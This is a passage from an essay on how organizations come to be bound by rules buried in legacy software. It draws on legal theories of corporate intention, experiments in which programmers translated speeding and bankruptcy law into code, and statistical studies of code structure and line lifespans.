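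The welfare office's program has most of these features. The office runs it on every application, and staff accept its results, much as Citron found that hearing officers tend to. The program contains the income limit because the board endorsed it. The program is weakest on access, because Otto can open his notebook and read the address, while the office receives only the words "not eligible". *Operationalising Extended Cognition* (Perrier, 2025) proposes measuring what a corporation knows by how efficiently it can get information and how reliable the results are. An office that would need a programmer for three weeks to find its own income limit would score badly, so although its program applies the limit in a fraction of a second, the office would be acting on a rule it does not know.

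Otto also corrects his notebook. If the museum has moved, he goes to the old address, discovers the mistake and crosses the address out. When the income limit in a program is out of date, the mistake affects the applicant, who has no access to the program to correct it.

In *The Extended Corporate Mind*, the legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis applies the extended-mind argument to companies. He argues that if a person's mind can include a calculator or a card index, a corporation's mind can include the algorithms it relies on. He wants to prevent companies from escaping liability by giving employees' work to machines. Corporate Crime Reporter's *Corporate Crime Escape Hatch* quotes him as writing that the law must sometimes treat corporations "as if" they know what is on their servers and intend what their automated systems decide. A court could have good reasons to treat a company this way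 without establishing that the company really has the intention.

In an earlier summary of his proposal, Diamantis (2019) suggested treating a company that uses algorithms as having the same mental states as one that does the same things through employees. This works well for a recent system. The comparison is awkward for a forgotten rule, because clerks who had refused everyone earning 1,000 or more would have known about the limit, whereas the people in the real office no longer do.

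A theory from Australian law avoids the comparison by looking only at what an organization does. Bant, in *Rethinking Public Responsibility*, argues that organizations show their intentions through the systems they use. Her analogy is a cook who follows a recipe for cake but produces pancakes. The first time, this may be a mistake, but if she keeps serving pancakes to customers, it is natural to conclude that she means to make them. The High Court of Australia endorsed this reasoning in 2024. LSJ, a magazine for Australian lawyers, reports that courts may now in some cases attribute intentions to a corporation directly from its systems, without finding a person who held them.

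Bant is responding to an excuse that executives of Australian financial companies gave to a royal commission. The companies had charged customers for services they never provided, usually through automatic deductions that ran for very long periods. The executives said that they had not known and that the charges were accidental, partly the fault of "legacy systems". If a company's intentions have to be some person's intentions, the company is cleared when no executive knew. Bant holds that a company shows it intends to take the money by continuing to take it.

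This reasoning is persuasive as long as the organization can see the results. The cook sees the pancakes, and a bank sees fees in its accounts, but a welfare office may never learn that its program turned away people it would have wanted to help. The High Court's case concerned a college that had deliberately removed safeguards to enrol unsuitable students and raise its revenue, so a court that accepts this reasoning could still hesitate over a rule that no living employee chose or knew about.

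### The forgotten payment

The argument against this view is that an intention is something its owner can compare with her other aims and give up. Suppose that twenty years ago a woman arranged a monthly bank payment to a charity and then forgot about it. The money still leaves her account because she once intended it to, but it would be odd to say that she intends this month's gift, especially if the charity has since taken up a cause she opposes. If her bank pointed out the payment, she would have to decide whether to continue it. The welfare office would be in the same position if a programmer discovered the income test and took it to the board.

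On this view the forgotten rule is a constraint on what the office does, like a low doorway in its building, or at most a habit. A defender of the rule might answer that habits belong to the people who have them. Someone who locks her front door every night without thinking still does so intentionally. But she would notice if the key stopped turning and could explain why she locks the door, while the office could neither notice if its income test stopped working nor explain why it applies the test.

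More seriously, the case against seems to reward forgetting. An organization could turn an embarrassing policy into a mere constraint by losing the minutes. One could reply that the organization is still responsible for carelessly leaving the rule in force, whether or not it intends it. Bant thinks this reply concedes too much. In her account, the Australian regulator accepted stories of mistake and negligence when it settled cases and sought penalties, and the law lost some of its power to condemn and deter.

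Part of the dispute disappears once one distinguishes an intention the office used to have from one it has now. The program carries out the intention of the board that voted for 1,000. That is also the intention of today's office to the extent that someone there could find the rule, see what it does and change it. An office that keeps its minutes and receives a yearly count of refusals by reason is much better able to do this than one that has neither, even if the two run identical programs.

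The arguments in favour do not cover every way in which a rule can get into a program.

| How 1,000 got into the program | Adoption by the office's procedure (French) | The program as a notebook (Clark and Chalmers) | Continued use (Bant) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The board voted for it | yes | yes, if access counts as easy enough | yes, once the office can see the results |
| A programmer interpreted "low incomes" | only if the programmer had authority to choose, or someone approved the figure | the aim of helping people on low incomes, but not the figure | yes, once the office can see the results |
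| A technical limit forced a workaround | no, since the board voted for 1,200 | no | yes, once the office can see the results |
| A programmer forgot to remove a test value | no | no, unless past endorsement is unnecessary | yes, once the office can see the results |

Clark and Chalmers were unsure whether past endorsement is necessary, since people may acquire beliefs without consciously accepting them. Without that condition, a forgotten test value would count as the office's belief about its limit just as much as a figure the board had debated for a month. Bant's argument applies to every row, but only because the office can see what is happening, which means it has not entirely forgotten the rule.

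The case against can also cover all four rows, because it depends only on what the office can do now, not on how the rule began. It fits the test value best and the board's vote least well, because in that case somebody with authority chose the rule and the program has applied it exactly as they asked.

Pettit's idea of an authoritative voice helps with two of the rows. If the board voted for 1,200 and a workaround enforces 999, the office's policy remains 1,200 however long the program fails to carry it out. If a later board looks up the limit in the program and formally declares that it is 1,000, the declaration makes that figure policy, even if it began as a test value. A clerk who reads the same figure to an applicant only reports what the program does.

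### Control without anyone's intention

A rule can control what people do whether or not anyone intends it. The French sociologist Bruno Latour made a related point in his 1991 essay "Technology Is Society Made Durable," whose title *From codex to code* (Acorroni, 2025) uses as its opening line. Latour's example was a hotel manager who wants guests to leave their room keys at the front desk. Asking them has little effect, and a written notice works slightly better. Then the manager attaches a heavy metal weight to each key, and most guests hand in their keys to be rid of the weight.

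The weight works on guests who have never read the notice, and it would keep working under a new manager who did not know why the keys were so heavy. Latour's claim is therefore about the durability of an arrangement, which can outlast the reason for it. The welfare office's program keeps the figure of 1,000 in force in much the same way. But the weight has the same effect on guests every year, whereas inflation steadily changes whom the figure excludes, so the program does not preserve even the arrangement that the board chose.

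According to Acorroni, the American legal scholar Lawrence Lessig held that four things regulate behaviour: law, social norms, markets and architecture, meaning the way the surroundings are built. If the welfare office wants fewer incomplete forms, it can ask for a legal penalty, tell applicants that careful people fill in every box, charge a fee for corrections, or use architecture, such as an online form that can't be submitted with a box left blank. Lessig argued that code is the architecture of computer networks, so whoever writes it regulates the people who use them.

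*Transparency, Compliance, And Contestability When Code Is(n't) Law* (Hicks, 2022) explains that people cannot disobey software because it blocks an action on the spot. Someone without the right password cannot break the rule that logging in requires one, because she fails to log in. An applicant who earns 1,004 cannot defy the income test either. The office therefore never faces open disobedience, which is one way legislators learn that a law has become unreasonable.

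Critics doubt that any of this makes code a kind of law. Acorroni reports the objection that only the state can make law, and also cites the legal scholar Tim Wu, who argues that people use code to get around laws too, as they did with file-sharing and copyright. According to Hicks, the legal scholar Laurence Diver agrees that code regulates but says that it lacks the checks that come before a law and the remedies that come after it. Diver wants people to establish code's legitimacy while they are designing it, because there is little room to reinterpret it once it is running, but it is too late to do that for a thirty-year-old program.

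Lessig's claim is true of all four origins in the table. A test value that a programmer forgot to remove regulates applicants as effectively as the board's decision would. So the fact that code regulates people is not evidence that anyone is using it to govern them.

### From the front desk to the designers

Officials have traditionally had some freedom in how they apply rules. In 1980 the political scientist Michael Lipsky argued that the people at the front desk largely determine what a policy means in practice, through the attention and leniency they give to each case. In 2002 Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis described how that freedom changed as large Dutch agencies automated decisions such as student grants and traffic fines. Officials first judged each file themselves, and later worked through screens that guided their decisions. Finally the computer decided routine cases, and the designers,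 analysts and lawyers who turned legislation into a computer system made the choices that mattered most.

Discretion thus moved from officials who met applicants to specialists who never did. *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* (Dedyaev, 2026) points out that this makes leniency harder. An official could soften a rule for one person, but softening a rule in a system requires redesigning the system. However, an official who can be lenient to one applicant can also be harsh to the next, while a program at least treats identical entries the same way.

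Bovens and Zouridis were writing about systems whose designers were still at work. The designers of legacy code used their discretion when they chose "below 1,000" and decided how to treat a blank box, and then they left. The front-desk staff did not get that discretion back, so nobody in the office exercises it until somebody reopens the design.

### Forgotten laws on paper

Organizations forget written rules too, so all this might seem to exaggerate the difference between software and paper. *Code Rot* (Ho, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) gives many examples from American law. The United States Code, which collects the permanent federal statutes, has about 33 million words. In the 1980s the Department of Justice tried to count the federal crimes and gave up after two years. One section still requires a Commissioner of Indian Affairs, a title out of use since 1981, to compile legal provisions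 for "Indian agents", whose posts no longer exist.

Ho and colleagues' explanation resembles the one for old code. Legislators gain more from passing new laws than from maintaining old ones, and no institution has the job of finding provisions that no longer work. Ho and colleagues worked with the city attorney's office and used a purpose-built AI search tool to help San Francisco prepare an ordinance of more than 350 pages that removed about a third of the city's reporting requirements. But new requirements can outnumber those removed, as when Congress abolished 48 reports in 2014 and created 70 new ones.

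Their most telling example is a 2005 law that requires the Federal Reserve to report annually on a programme of one-dollar coins bearing the portraits of presidents. The Treasury stopped minting the coins for circulation in December 2011, and the programme ended in 2016. Since 2012 the Federal Reserve has used the report to recommend abolishing the report, but it still has to write one. So a rule can outlive its purpose without anyone forgetting it, if the people who see the problem lack the power to change the rule and the people with that power ignore the problem.

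The objection is therefore right that old rules are forgotten and are hard to get rid of, but a written rule takes effect only when a person reads it and acts on it. For decades nobody has had reason to do that with the section on Indian agents, so it does nothing. The Federal Reserve's staff could add a request for repeal because they had to write the report themselves. If a program had produced the report from a template in 2005, it would have gone on sending Congress the figures for a coin that no longer existed, without requesting repeal. A program applies its income test to every application without anyone reading the test, so the office can forget the test completely while it remains in force.

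When rules are on paper, an official can revive a forgotten law against someone she dislikes, whereas a program does not single people out. But an official can also choose not to enforce a rule. Talbert (2026), in *When Government Algorithms Quietly Become Rules*, shows how software can remove that possibility even where a person formally makes the decision. American immigration officers use a risk assessment program to help decide whom to detain. Without issuing a formal rule, the agency changed the program's settings so that it could no longer recommend release. One study that Talbert cites estimated that this cut releases by half.

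Disability examiners at the Social Security Administration must use a program that takes them through a fixed series of questions and produces the official explanation of each decision. If the program leaves out a line of reasoning that the law allows, an examiner cannot add it for an individual applicant. Talbert adds that the omitted reasoning is also missing from the record, so a judge who reviews the case has no sign that it was available.

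## Controlled experiments: programmers turning legal rules into software

It is usually hard to find out how government software came to leave out something the law allows. Escher, Bilik and colleagues (2024) note in *Code-ifying the Law* that people can find errors in legal software through audits and court cases but can only speculate about where the errors came from. In an experiment, researchers know exactly what text they gave the programmers and can compare it with the finished programs.

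This lets them look for an *unnoticed choice*, a decision about how to treat people that a programmer makes while writing code without anyone recognizing it as a decision. The welfare office's treatment of blank income boxes could be one. Demonstrating an unnoticed choice requires evidence both that another programmer could have coded the same text differently and that the people involved didn't realize there was anything to decide.

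Scholars have recommended two safeguards against bad translations of law into code, and Escher and colleagues say that both were untested. The legal scholar Harry Surden suggested that software suits laws with predictable outcomes, such as personal income tax rules, better than laws that call for judgement. Others recommend putting a lawyer on the programming team. If predictability were enough, a speed limit should be easy to translate into code, since it only requires checking whether a car's speed is above the posted number.

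### Fifty-two programs for one commute

In 2013 Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog, John Nelson and Gregory Conti presented *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?* at a Stanford conference on robots and the law. They had asked 52 programmers to write software to enforce speed limits. Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013) describes the programmers as third-year computer science students at West Point, the American military academy. The students had two weeks to work with data from the on-board computer of a commuter's Toyota Prius and a realistic list of speed limits that the experimenters had compiled by hand.

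Each student worked alone on a program to count the violations in an hour-long drive and issue mock tickets. All the programs used the same drive and the same limits. Their output ranged from no tickets to a ticket for every reading above the limit, according to *Strict-ish liability?*, a post on Oxford University's Practical Ethics blog.

This can happen without anyone making an arithmetic mistake. Suppose the limit is 30 miles per hour and the car records its speed once a second. For ten seconds the readings are 31, 32, 33, 34, 36, 37, 36, 34, 32 and 31. The driver stays below the limit before and after that.

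| What the programmer takes an offence to be | Tickets |
|---|---|
| Every reading above 30 | 10 |
| Every reading more than 5 above the limit | 3 |
| Every unbroken run of readings above 30 | 1 |
| Every reading more than 10 above the limit | 0 |

Each definition also has odd consequences. If the driver had braked to 30 in the fifth second, the program that counts unbroken runs would have issued two tickets, and the driver would have paid twice as much for slowing down. If the car recorded its speed ten times a second, the program that counts readings would issue about a hundred tickets for the same ten seconds. The size of the penalty would then depend on a recording rate that an engineer might have chosen for an unrelated purpose.

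The speed limit doesn't settle how many offences a driver commits by speeding for ten seconds. Lawmakers had no reason to consider the question, because a police officer with a speed gun cannot watch a car continuously. The experimenters pointed out that an automated system can, so a programmer has to decide whether consecutive readings are one offence or many, and whether a longer violation is more serious.

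The programmers also had no neutral way to handle small violations. Ars Technica notes that most police officers let drivers exceed the limit by 5 or 10 miles per hour. A program with no tolerance follows the text of the law but treats drivers more harshly than most officers do, while one with a tolerance of 5 miles per hour preserves the usual practice by adding a number that no legislature voted for. There is a practical case for some tolerance, since the car in the experiment went over the limit on hills even with its cruise control set exactly to the limit. *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement* (Hartzog, Conti and colleagues, 2015) mentions that red-light cameras often have a grace period of 0.1 to 0.2 seconds, a figure that somebody also had to choose.

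Like Grimmelmann, Hartzog and colleagues argue that automation requires people to make all decisions about context in advance. They accept that automation could reduce biased enforcement by treating every driver alike, but each of the students' programs would have consistently applied a different rule.

### How much of the spread came from the programmers

The experimenters did not give all 52 programmers the same instructions. They told one group to implement "the letter of the law". They also wrote a detailed specification, which a computer scientist and a lawyer checked for accuracy, and explained it aloud to one of the groups. The range from no tickets to one per reading covers all the groups together, so it may overstate how much programmers differ when they have identical instructions. It also doesn't show how much the specification brought the programs into agreement.

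The experimenters concluded that programs would vary widely unless the legislature or the police took extra precautions, such as drafting a specification and testing the software rigorously. Even with a perfect specification, someone would have to decide what counts as one offence, but that decision would pass from a programmer to whoever writes the specification, who may have the authority to make it. One reason the experimenters warned against leaving the coding of laws to outside contractors, according to Robohub's conference report *We Robot Conference* (2013), is that details that look minor can change the outcome enough to need a decision by someone with actual rule-making power.

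When the experimenters later discussed the programs with the students, some students found that theirs issued far more tickets than a police officer would, especially in the group that had followed the letter of the law. Robohub reports that, when asked, all but one of the students said they would not want to drive on roads policed by their own programs. The remaining student said she would agree if she could build in a secret exception for herself.

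This experiment is therefore better evidence that one rule can become many policies than that the programmers didn't notice the choices they were making. A student who wrote a loop that issued a ticket for every reading may have known that she could have grouped the readings. The finished program doesn't record whether she knew, so finding out requires observing programmers as they work.

### Recording the work on a bankruptcy law

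Escher and colleagues ran such an experiment in 2021 with 25 participants in 15 teams. Five computer scientists worked alone, eight worked in pairs, and six each worked with a law student. The computer scientists were advanced students or recent graduates who had worked as programmers in industry and had taken no graduate courses in law. The law students were in their second or third year and had professional legal experience. Because of the pandemic, everyone worked remotely on laptops that the researchers delivered. The researchers recorded more than 100 hours of screens and conversations, and their software saved a copy of the code every thirty seconds.

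The task was to build a small website that would ask a person about her debts and predict whether part of the US Bankruptcy Code applied to her. Bankruptcy cancels many debts, but the chosen passage lists some that it does not cancel:

- debts from fraud, embezzlement or theft;
- domestic support, such as child support and alimony;
- certain student debts, unless repaying them would cause the debtor and her dependants "undue hardship".

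The researchers chose this passage because it contains both kinds of law that Surden distinguishes. Its structure is settled. A court considers each debt separately, so owing child support doesn't affect whether someone's student loans can be cancelled. But "undue hardship" calls for judgement, and American courts use two different tests for it.

Most of the computer scientists thought the job was easy. One said, "Maybe I'm missing something, but this seems very simple." The median computer scientist spent 6.92 minutes on legal research online, compared with 30.67 minutes for the median law student. The computer scientists mostly looked up individual words with Google and often copied what they found into their code, without discussing whether a site was reliable or even concerned bankruptcy. One searched for "dependents", found tax pages, and didn't realize that bankruptcy law defines the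 word differently. Five of the six law students used professional legal databases, where they could also check whether a higher court had overruled a decision.

### Errors in the part of the law that was clear

Only two of the fifteen tools gave correct and complete advice about all three kinds of debt. One came from the nine teams without a law student and the other from the six teams with one.

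Several teams of computer scientists believed that a person could escape debts from fraud by enrolling in school or taking out a student loan. When one pair discussed this reading, one partner said that it "doesn't seem right" but that it seemed to match the text. They noticed the strange result but attributed it to Congress, when it came from their own interpretation. So people can know what their program does without realizing that they chose it.

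Other teams thought that anyone who had ever paid child support was ineligible for bankruptcy. Their tools stopped as soon as a user reported owing child support, without asking about other debts. Bankruptcy will not cancel child support, but it may cancel student loans if repaying them would cause undue hardship. A woman who owed both would not learn from these tools that her loans might be canceled.

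This kind of error is easy to miss in testing. Three kinds of debt can occur in eight combinations, including none of them. A tool that asks about fraud, child support and student loans in that order, and stops at the first "yes", gives complete advice only in the four combinations where the user has at most one of these debts. A programmer who tests it with one kind of debt at a time will see only right answers. All fifteen teams had tested their own tools, but Escher and colleagues still found such errors by inventing debtors who had several kinds of debt at once.

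### What the law students could not pass on

The law students seem to have understood the passage, since Escher and colleagues report that the students said nothing incorrect when they discussed the law directly. The errors arose in getting the law from the student into the code.

Programmers often repeated the design back wrongly after hearing it explained aloud, so five of the six mixed teams wrote it down, usually as an outline of questions with instructions for what to do after each answer. These outlines worked as small specifications, but they had gaps. One left out whether the tool should continue or stop after a "yes" to its third question. In several teams, the law student never gave instructions for people with more than one kind of debt, so the programmer had to guess.

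Once an outline existed, the programmers treated it as the authority. Some kept following written instructions that their partners had since changed in conversation. When one law student objected that the tool jumped to the wrong question, the programmer replied that any problem must lie in the outline, and the team made no further changes. In half of the mixed teams, the law student took no part in testing. In one case, a programmer saw an error, ran the program again with slightly different inputs, got no error and declared that it worked, and the law student accepted this.

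In the mixed team that succeeded, the law student kept returning to the statute and read out court decisions about particular debtors, and the programmer's questions about them led to changes in the design. The law student also asked what each of the program's files did, and eventually wrote instructions close to code, with explicit "if" and "else if" branches. Both partners learned to explain why the tool was built as it was, which fits Naur's account. In the successful team without a law student, one partner thought the three kinds of debt depended on each other, but the other looked up the passage on a consumer law organization's website and convinced the first partner that they did not.

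These results suggest that adding a lawyer isn't enough to prevent errors, but they don't show that lawyers make no difference. The success rates were one in six (17%) and one in nine (11%), and one more success in either group would have doubled its rate. The mixed teams also had only one programmer each, while four of the other teams had two.

### Making "undue hardship" harsher

Law students made a clear difference to how the teams handled "undue hardship". None of the nine teams without one recognized that the phrase was legally ambiguous. Six of them asked users whether repayment would cause undue hardship, which left the question to the people least able to answer it. Two borrowed a definition from disability law, although it concerned hardship to employers. The remaining team left out the exception, so its tool treated every student debt as impossible to cancel. Three teams found one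 of the courts' tests in their research but kept to the wording of the statute.

All six law students saw the ambiguity. One had the tool send users to a lawyer instead of resolving it. The other five teams started from the courts' tests and made them stricter. Most American courts use the Brunner test, named after a 1987 case, which requires debtors to prove three things: that they cannot maintain a "minimal" standard of living while repaying the loans, that this is likely to continue, and that they have tried in good faith to repay. A minority of courts use a more lenient test of all the circumstances. Three teams included only the Brunner test, and two combined it with the lenient one in a way no court does.

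The teams then replaced vague words with firm ones. Many of the law students turned "minimal standard of living" into the federal poverty line, about $30,000 a year for a household of four. Courts have cancelled the loans of people who earned more than that. A family of four with an income of $31,000 might persuade a judge, but a tool with this cutoff would tell them they do not qualify. Another team asked users whether they would be unable to afford "food, water, or minimal basic necessities". Courts do not require people to be that poor, and one allowed for some small recreation, such as watching television or keeping a pet.

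The law students did not seem to want to be hard on debtors. They believed that a computer needs clear categories, and the stricter version of a test was usually the clearer one. One student explained that vague wording would confuse users and that "we won't be able to code it". But the students' ideas about software limited the tools more than the software did, because a programmer could have written a question about televisions and pets as easily as one about the poverty line, or told borderline users that a judge might decide either way.

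Escher and colleagues suggest that resolving ambiguity in code may systematically remove opportunities for leniency, but they leave this for future research. In principle, a precise rule can be more generous than the vague one it replaces. Some of the West Point students wrote programs that issued no tickets, so translation into code doesn't always make a rule harsher. It may matter that these students were drivers and knew how police officers behave, whereas few people know how a bankruptcy judge treats someone with a pet.

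### Who noticed the choices

After finishing, each participant answered two questions about the tool. Sixteen of the nineteen computer scientists and four of the six law students were willing to put it on a website that gives legal advice to the public. The other question described a busy court where clerks without legal training would record the tool's output as the official outcome of a case. Fifteen computer scientists and no law students agreed to this use.

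The computer scientists' answers, compared with the two correct tools, are the best evidence in either experiment that choices about people's rights can go unnoticed. They had made a series of decisions about who could get relief, but they thought they had copied out the law. The mistakes they worried about were bugs that further testing would catch. The only two computer scientists who had discussed the law at length with their partners refused to let a court use their tools.

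The law students' choices are harder to classify. They hadn't noticed the faults in how their tools handled several debts, but their reading of "undue hardship" was at least partly deliberate. They knew they were simplifying, and the one who defended the Brunner test knew it was stricter than the alternative. A later programmer who found the poverty line in the code could reasonably assume that the law required it.

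### Professional teams and independent review

Escher and colleagues compare their setting to that of nonprofit organizations and "legal hackathons", events at which small teams build a tool in a few hours. They warn against extending the results to companies with large budgets, long schedules, project managers and standard engineering practices, such as the maker of TurboTax, an American tax-return program refined over decades. The teams might also have cooperated differently if they had worked together for longer. Because American law relies heavily on earlier court decisions, the results are less informative about countries where judges work mainly from a written code.

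Experienced, well-funded programmers still have to interpret the law. According to Robohub, Surden, who chaired the session where the speeding experiment was presented, said that TurboTax involves many judgements and design decisions, which the tax authorities accept more or less without question. Neither experiment included a large company, which may be more likely than a student to notice that it is making such decisions.

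The experiments also did not compare software with officials who apply the same rule by hand. Two police officers might disagree about ten seconds of speeding, and a tired clerk might forget to ask about student loans. A mistake in a program spreads further, because it affects everyone who has the same combination of debts, while a clerk's oversight affects the people she sees that day. The experiments cannot show how long such a mistake would last, because nobody outside them depended on the programs.

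Review by an independent expert might have caught many of the errors. One of the computer scientists proposed something similar, and would gladly offer the tool to a court once a lawyer had checked that each of its ten or so possible outcomes was correct. But that check could miss a tool that stops too early, because every message in it can be legally correct. The lawyer would also need to know which debtors never reach the message about student loans, and a list of outcomes doesn't show that. A better test of review would give finished tools to lawyers who had not helped build them, have half check the messages and half try out hypothetical debtors with several kinds of debt, and count the errors each group found.

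## Statistical studies: how closely code follows the organization, how long it lasts and what its age costs

To study how programs age, researchers collect software that people have used and changed for years and count things such as the links between its parts, the years a line of code stays in place, and the payments that reach people late. These counts can test some of the claims about how software gets its structure and why it lasts, but they don't measure intention, so they cannot show whether the welfare office's limit of 1,000 was a policy or an accident.

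### Pairs of programs that do the same job

Conway argued that a system takes its structure from the communication inside the organization that built it. The two could also match because the job itself determines both the parts of the system and who has to talk to whom. MacCormack, Baldwin and Rusnak (2012), in *Exploring the duality between product and organizational architectures*, point out that most earlier studies looked at a single project. Either explanation fits the kind of findings these studies produced. In one, engineers developing a jet engine tended to communicate where their parts of the engine met. In another, programmers finished tasks sooner when their communication followed the links in the code.

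MacCormack and colleagues therefore compared pairs of programs that do the same job but come from different kinds of organization. One program in each pair came from a software company, where a small full-time team works in one place under managers. The other came from an open-source project, whose code anyone can read and change. Its contributors are largely volunteers with different employers, and nobody has formal authority over them. The two programs should have similar structures if the job determines structure, but the open-source program should be more *modular* if the organization does, meaning that programmers can change one part with little effect on the others.

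The researchers extracted the links between parts from the code automatically and entered them in a *design structure matrix*, a square grid with a row and a column for every part and a mark wherever one part relies on another. They used the matrix to work out how far a change might spread. Suppose the welfare office's software has four parts and three links. The letters program relies on the payments program, which relies on the eligibility program, which relies on a table of limits. A change to the table could affect three other parts, a change to eligibility two, and a change to payments one. That makes six of the twelve possible routes from one part to another. If letters, payments and eligibility each relied only on the table, there would still be three links but only three routes.

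In every pair, the open-source program was significantly more modular. The potential for a change in one part to spread to others differed by as much as a factor of eight.

This is good evidence that the job alone does not fix the structure. It is weaker evidence that the organization created the difference, because a tangled program may never attract enough volunteers to succeed. MacCormack and colleagues note that Linus Torvalds, who started the Linux operating system, suggested that open-source development only works if the software is modular. If he is right, volunteers could write tangled programs as often as companies do, and a comparison of successful products would still show the same pattern, because most of the volunteers' tangled programs would have failed early. The study also sorts organizations into two broad types, whereas Conway's derivation concerns whether particular groups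 talked to each other.

The expanded version of *The Mirroring Hypothesis*, which covers 142 studies instead of 102, sorts the evidence by type of organization. Mirroring is common but not universal in studies of firms and of whole industries. Studies of open collaborative projects, most of which concern software, generally do not support the hypothesis. The review's explanation is that digital tools give people new ways to coordinate. For example, a contributor can read another part's current code and its history without contacting the person who wrote it.

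This result and the one from the matched pairs can both be true, though they seem to contradict each other. Loosely organized groups may build more modular programs than companies do, and their members may still work on linked parts without the direct contact that Conway expected. The exception would disappear under nLab's broad definition of communication, which includes reading documentation.

If reading can replace conversation, departures should do less damage than Naur feared. But open-source projects are a favourable case, because they keep a public record of changes and a contributor who gets stuck can often find someone to ask. Few people who inherit a thirty-year-old benefit program have either advantage.

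In their review, Colfer and Baldwin think that matching the organization to the system saves scarce mental effort, because people need to keep up only with the colleagues whose work affects theirs. They also describe a "mirroring trap", in which a firm organized around its present design can overlook a better way of fitting the parts together. MacCormack and colleagues give the example of photolithography, the equipment that prints circuits on chips, where the market leader changed with every new generation of machines. An organization can therefore help keep an old design in place, even though the design originally came from the organization. Colfer and Baldwin recommend that firms in fast-moving industries know about more than they make. In the welfare office, that would mean employing someone who understands the payments program even after a contractor has taken it over.

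### How long a line lasts

*Software evolution* (Spinellis and colleagues, 2021) tracks 290 million lines of code from when programmers added them. The lines come from 89 open-source projects, each with at least ten years of history and changes in at least 85% of its weeks. A line "dies" when someone deletes it or alters anything in it except the spacing.

In a typical project, nearly 30% of the lines were still in place when the data ended, so their full lifespans were unknown. Leaving them out would make code seem shorter-lived than it is. Spinellis and colleagues used the Kaplan–Meier estimate, a standard method from medical statistics that counts each line for as long as it could be observed. Suppose 10 of 100 lines disappear in their first year, and another 30 are only a year old when the data end. If 12 of the remaining 60 disappear in their second year, the survival rates are 90% for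 the first year and 80% for the second, so the estimated share that survives both is 0.9 × 0.8, or 72%.

By this method, half of the lines in the median project lasted no more than 2.37 years. The median lifespan was below 1.54 years in a quarter of the projects and above 4.25 years in another quarter. The longest median that the researchers could calculate was ten years, and the shortest was less than an hour, in a video program that had imported another project's code in bulk.

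Suppose lines disappeared at a constant rate, as radioactive atoms do. With a median life of 2.4 years, 24 years would be ten half-lives, and the share of lines left would be (1/2)¹⁰, or about one in a thousand. Code that survives for decades would then be a freak. But Spinellis and colleagues found that the risk to a line falls as it gets older, in all 89 projects. They described this with a Weibull curve, which can be written in terms of the median life m:

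share of lines left after t years = 0.5 raised to the power (t / m)^α

The risk is constant if the shape α is 1 and falls with age if α is below 1. The median α across the projects was 0.52, which gives a very different long-run result from a constant risk.

| Age of the code | Lines left at a constant rate | Lines left with a shape of 0.52 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.4 years | 50% | 50% |
| 4.8 years | 25% | 37% |
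| 12 years | 3.1% | 20% |
| 24 years | 0.1% | 10% |

With a risk of change that falls as lines age, programmers remove or alter about 36% of lines in their first year but only about 5% of the remaining lines in the twenty-fourth. At a constant rate, they would remove or alter a quarter of the remaining lines every year. The estimate that 10% of lines survive 24 years is rough. It combines the median life and the median curve shape, which come from different projects, and it extends the curve well beyond most of the data because few projects were close to 24 years old. Curve shapes from the middle half of the projects give between 5% and 15%. Even 5% is about fifty times what would remain at a constant rate.

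### Old lines that are safe and old lines that nobody dares to touch

A falling risk has at least two possible causes. Each line might become less likely to be removed as it ages, because it has proved reliable or because programmers grow afraid to touch it. Or lines might differ from the start, so that mostly sturdy ones are left once the fragile ones have been removed.

The second possibility does not require any line's risk to change as it ages. Suppose that 50 of 100 lines have a constant half-life of one year and the other 50 have a constant half-life of ten years. Half of the 100 are gone after about 2.6 years. After 24 years, the short-lived lines are all gone and nine or ten of the long-lived ones are left. These figures are close to those for the median project. Spinellis and colleagues fitted a separate curve to each project, so differences between projects cannot explain the falling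 risk, but differences between lines within a project could.

They mention the kinder explanation, that old lines have "proved their mettle", but also that such lines may have a "don't touch" status. Some of their results fit the second explanation. In 81 of the 89 projects, lines removed by their own author had a shorter median life than lines removed by somebody else. Lines that had lasted longer also tended to be removed by people who had been with the project longer, with a median correlation of 0.42, where 1 is a perfect correlation. The time a line's author had been with the project had almost no correlation with how long the line lasted.

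This is consistent with Naur and Parnas's argument that removing old code takes knowledge that newcomers lack. But part of the difference between authors and other people is unavoidable, because a line that outlasts its author's time on a project can only be removed by someone else. People also correct their own recent work. A better test would take lines of the same age and compare those whose authors had left with those whose authors had stayed.

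The results also depend on which projects were studied. Spinellis and colleagues chose popular projects in active development, and warn that privately owned and custom-built systems are underrepresented. A benefit program that receives only small repairs might keep a much larger share of its old lines, because lines disappear only when someone changes or deletes them.

### When the line dies and the rule lives

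A rule can outlast the line of code that encodes it. Suppose a programmer in the welfare office replaces `if income < 1000` with `if monthlyIncome < incomeLimit` and sets `incomeLimit` to 1,000 elsewhere. The original line has died by the definition in *Software evolution*, but the office treats every applicant as before.

Gurov (2026), in *Mismeasuring the Life of a Line of Code*, shows how much such rewriting can affect the measured life of code. He studied 32.5 million lines in 120 TypeScript projects and matched deleted lines with similar added lines. The median life was 1.3 years when he counted every moved or rewritten line as dead, and 3.0 years when he followed lines through their moves and rewrites. Checking by hand, he found that his matching method missed about a quarter of the deaths, so the longer figure may be somewhat too long.

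Even that method tracks the text of the code. A rule could survive a complete rewrite in another language, though every line would count as deleted. A line can also stay the same while its effect changes, because a programmer adds an exception before it or inflation changes whom its threshold excludes. Statistics about lines are therefore only a rough guide to how long rules last. They probably underestimate it, since programmers rewrite code far more often than anyone reviews a policy.

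Gurov also looked at how lines disappear. Of 11 million removed lines, 45% disappeared when someone deleted a whole file, and another 19% in changes that removed more than a hundred lines of a file at once. Among lines that a programmer had added together and that were later removed, two thirds disappeared together in a single change.

So programmers usually delete lines without judging each one individually. A programmer who keeps or removes the old letters module keeps or removes its sensible rules and its mistakes together. That makes it less likely that organizations remove accidental rules much faster than adopted ones, at least when the two are in the same module. Gurov did not classify lines by whether anyone had intended them, so his figures don't show this directly.

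His attempts to predict which lines programmers would remove support the same conclusion. He gave statistical models up to 196 facts known when a line was written, such as its length, its author and the size of the change that added it. Given two lines from the same project, the models correctly picked which one programmers would remove first 54% to 57% of the time, only slightly better than chance. For small local edits, they were right 71% of the time. Removal depended mainly on the project. After he allowed for the features of individual lines, programmers removed lines at 12.5 times the rate in projects near the top of the range as in projects near the bottom.

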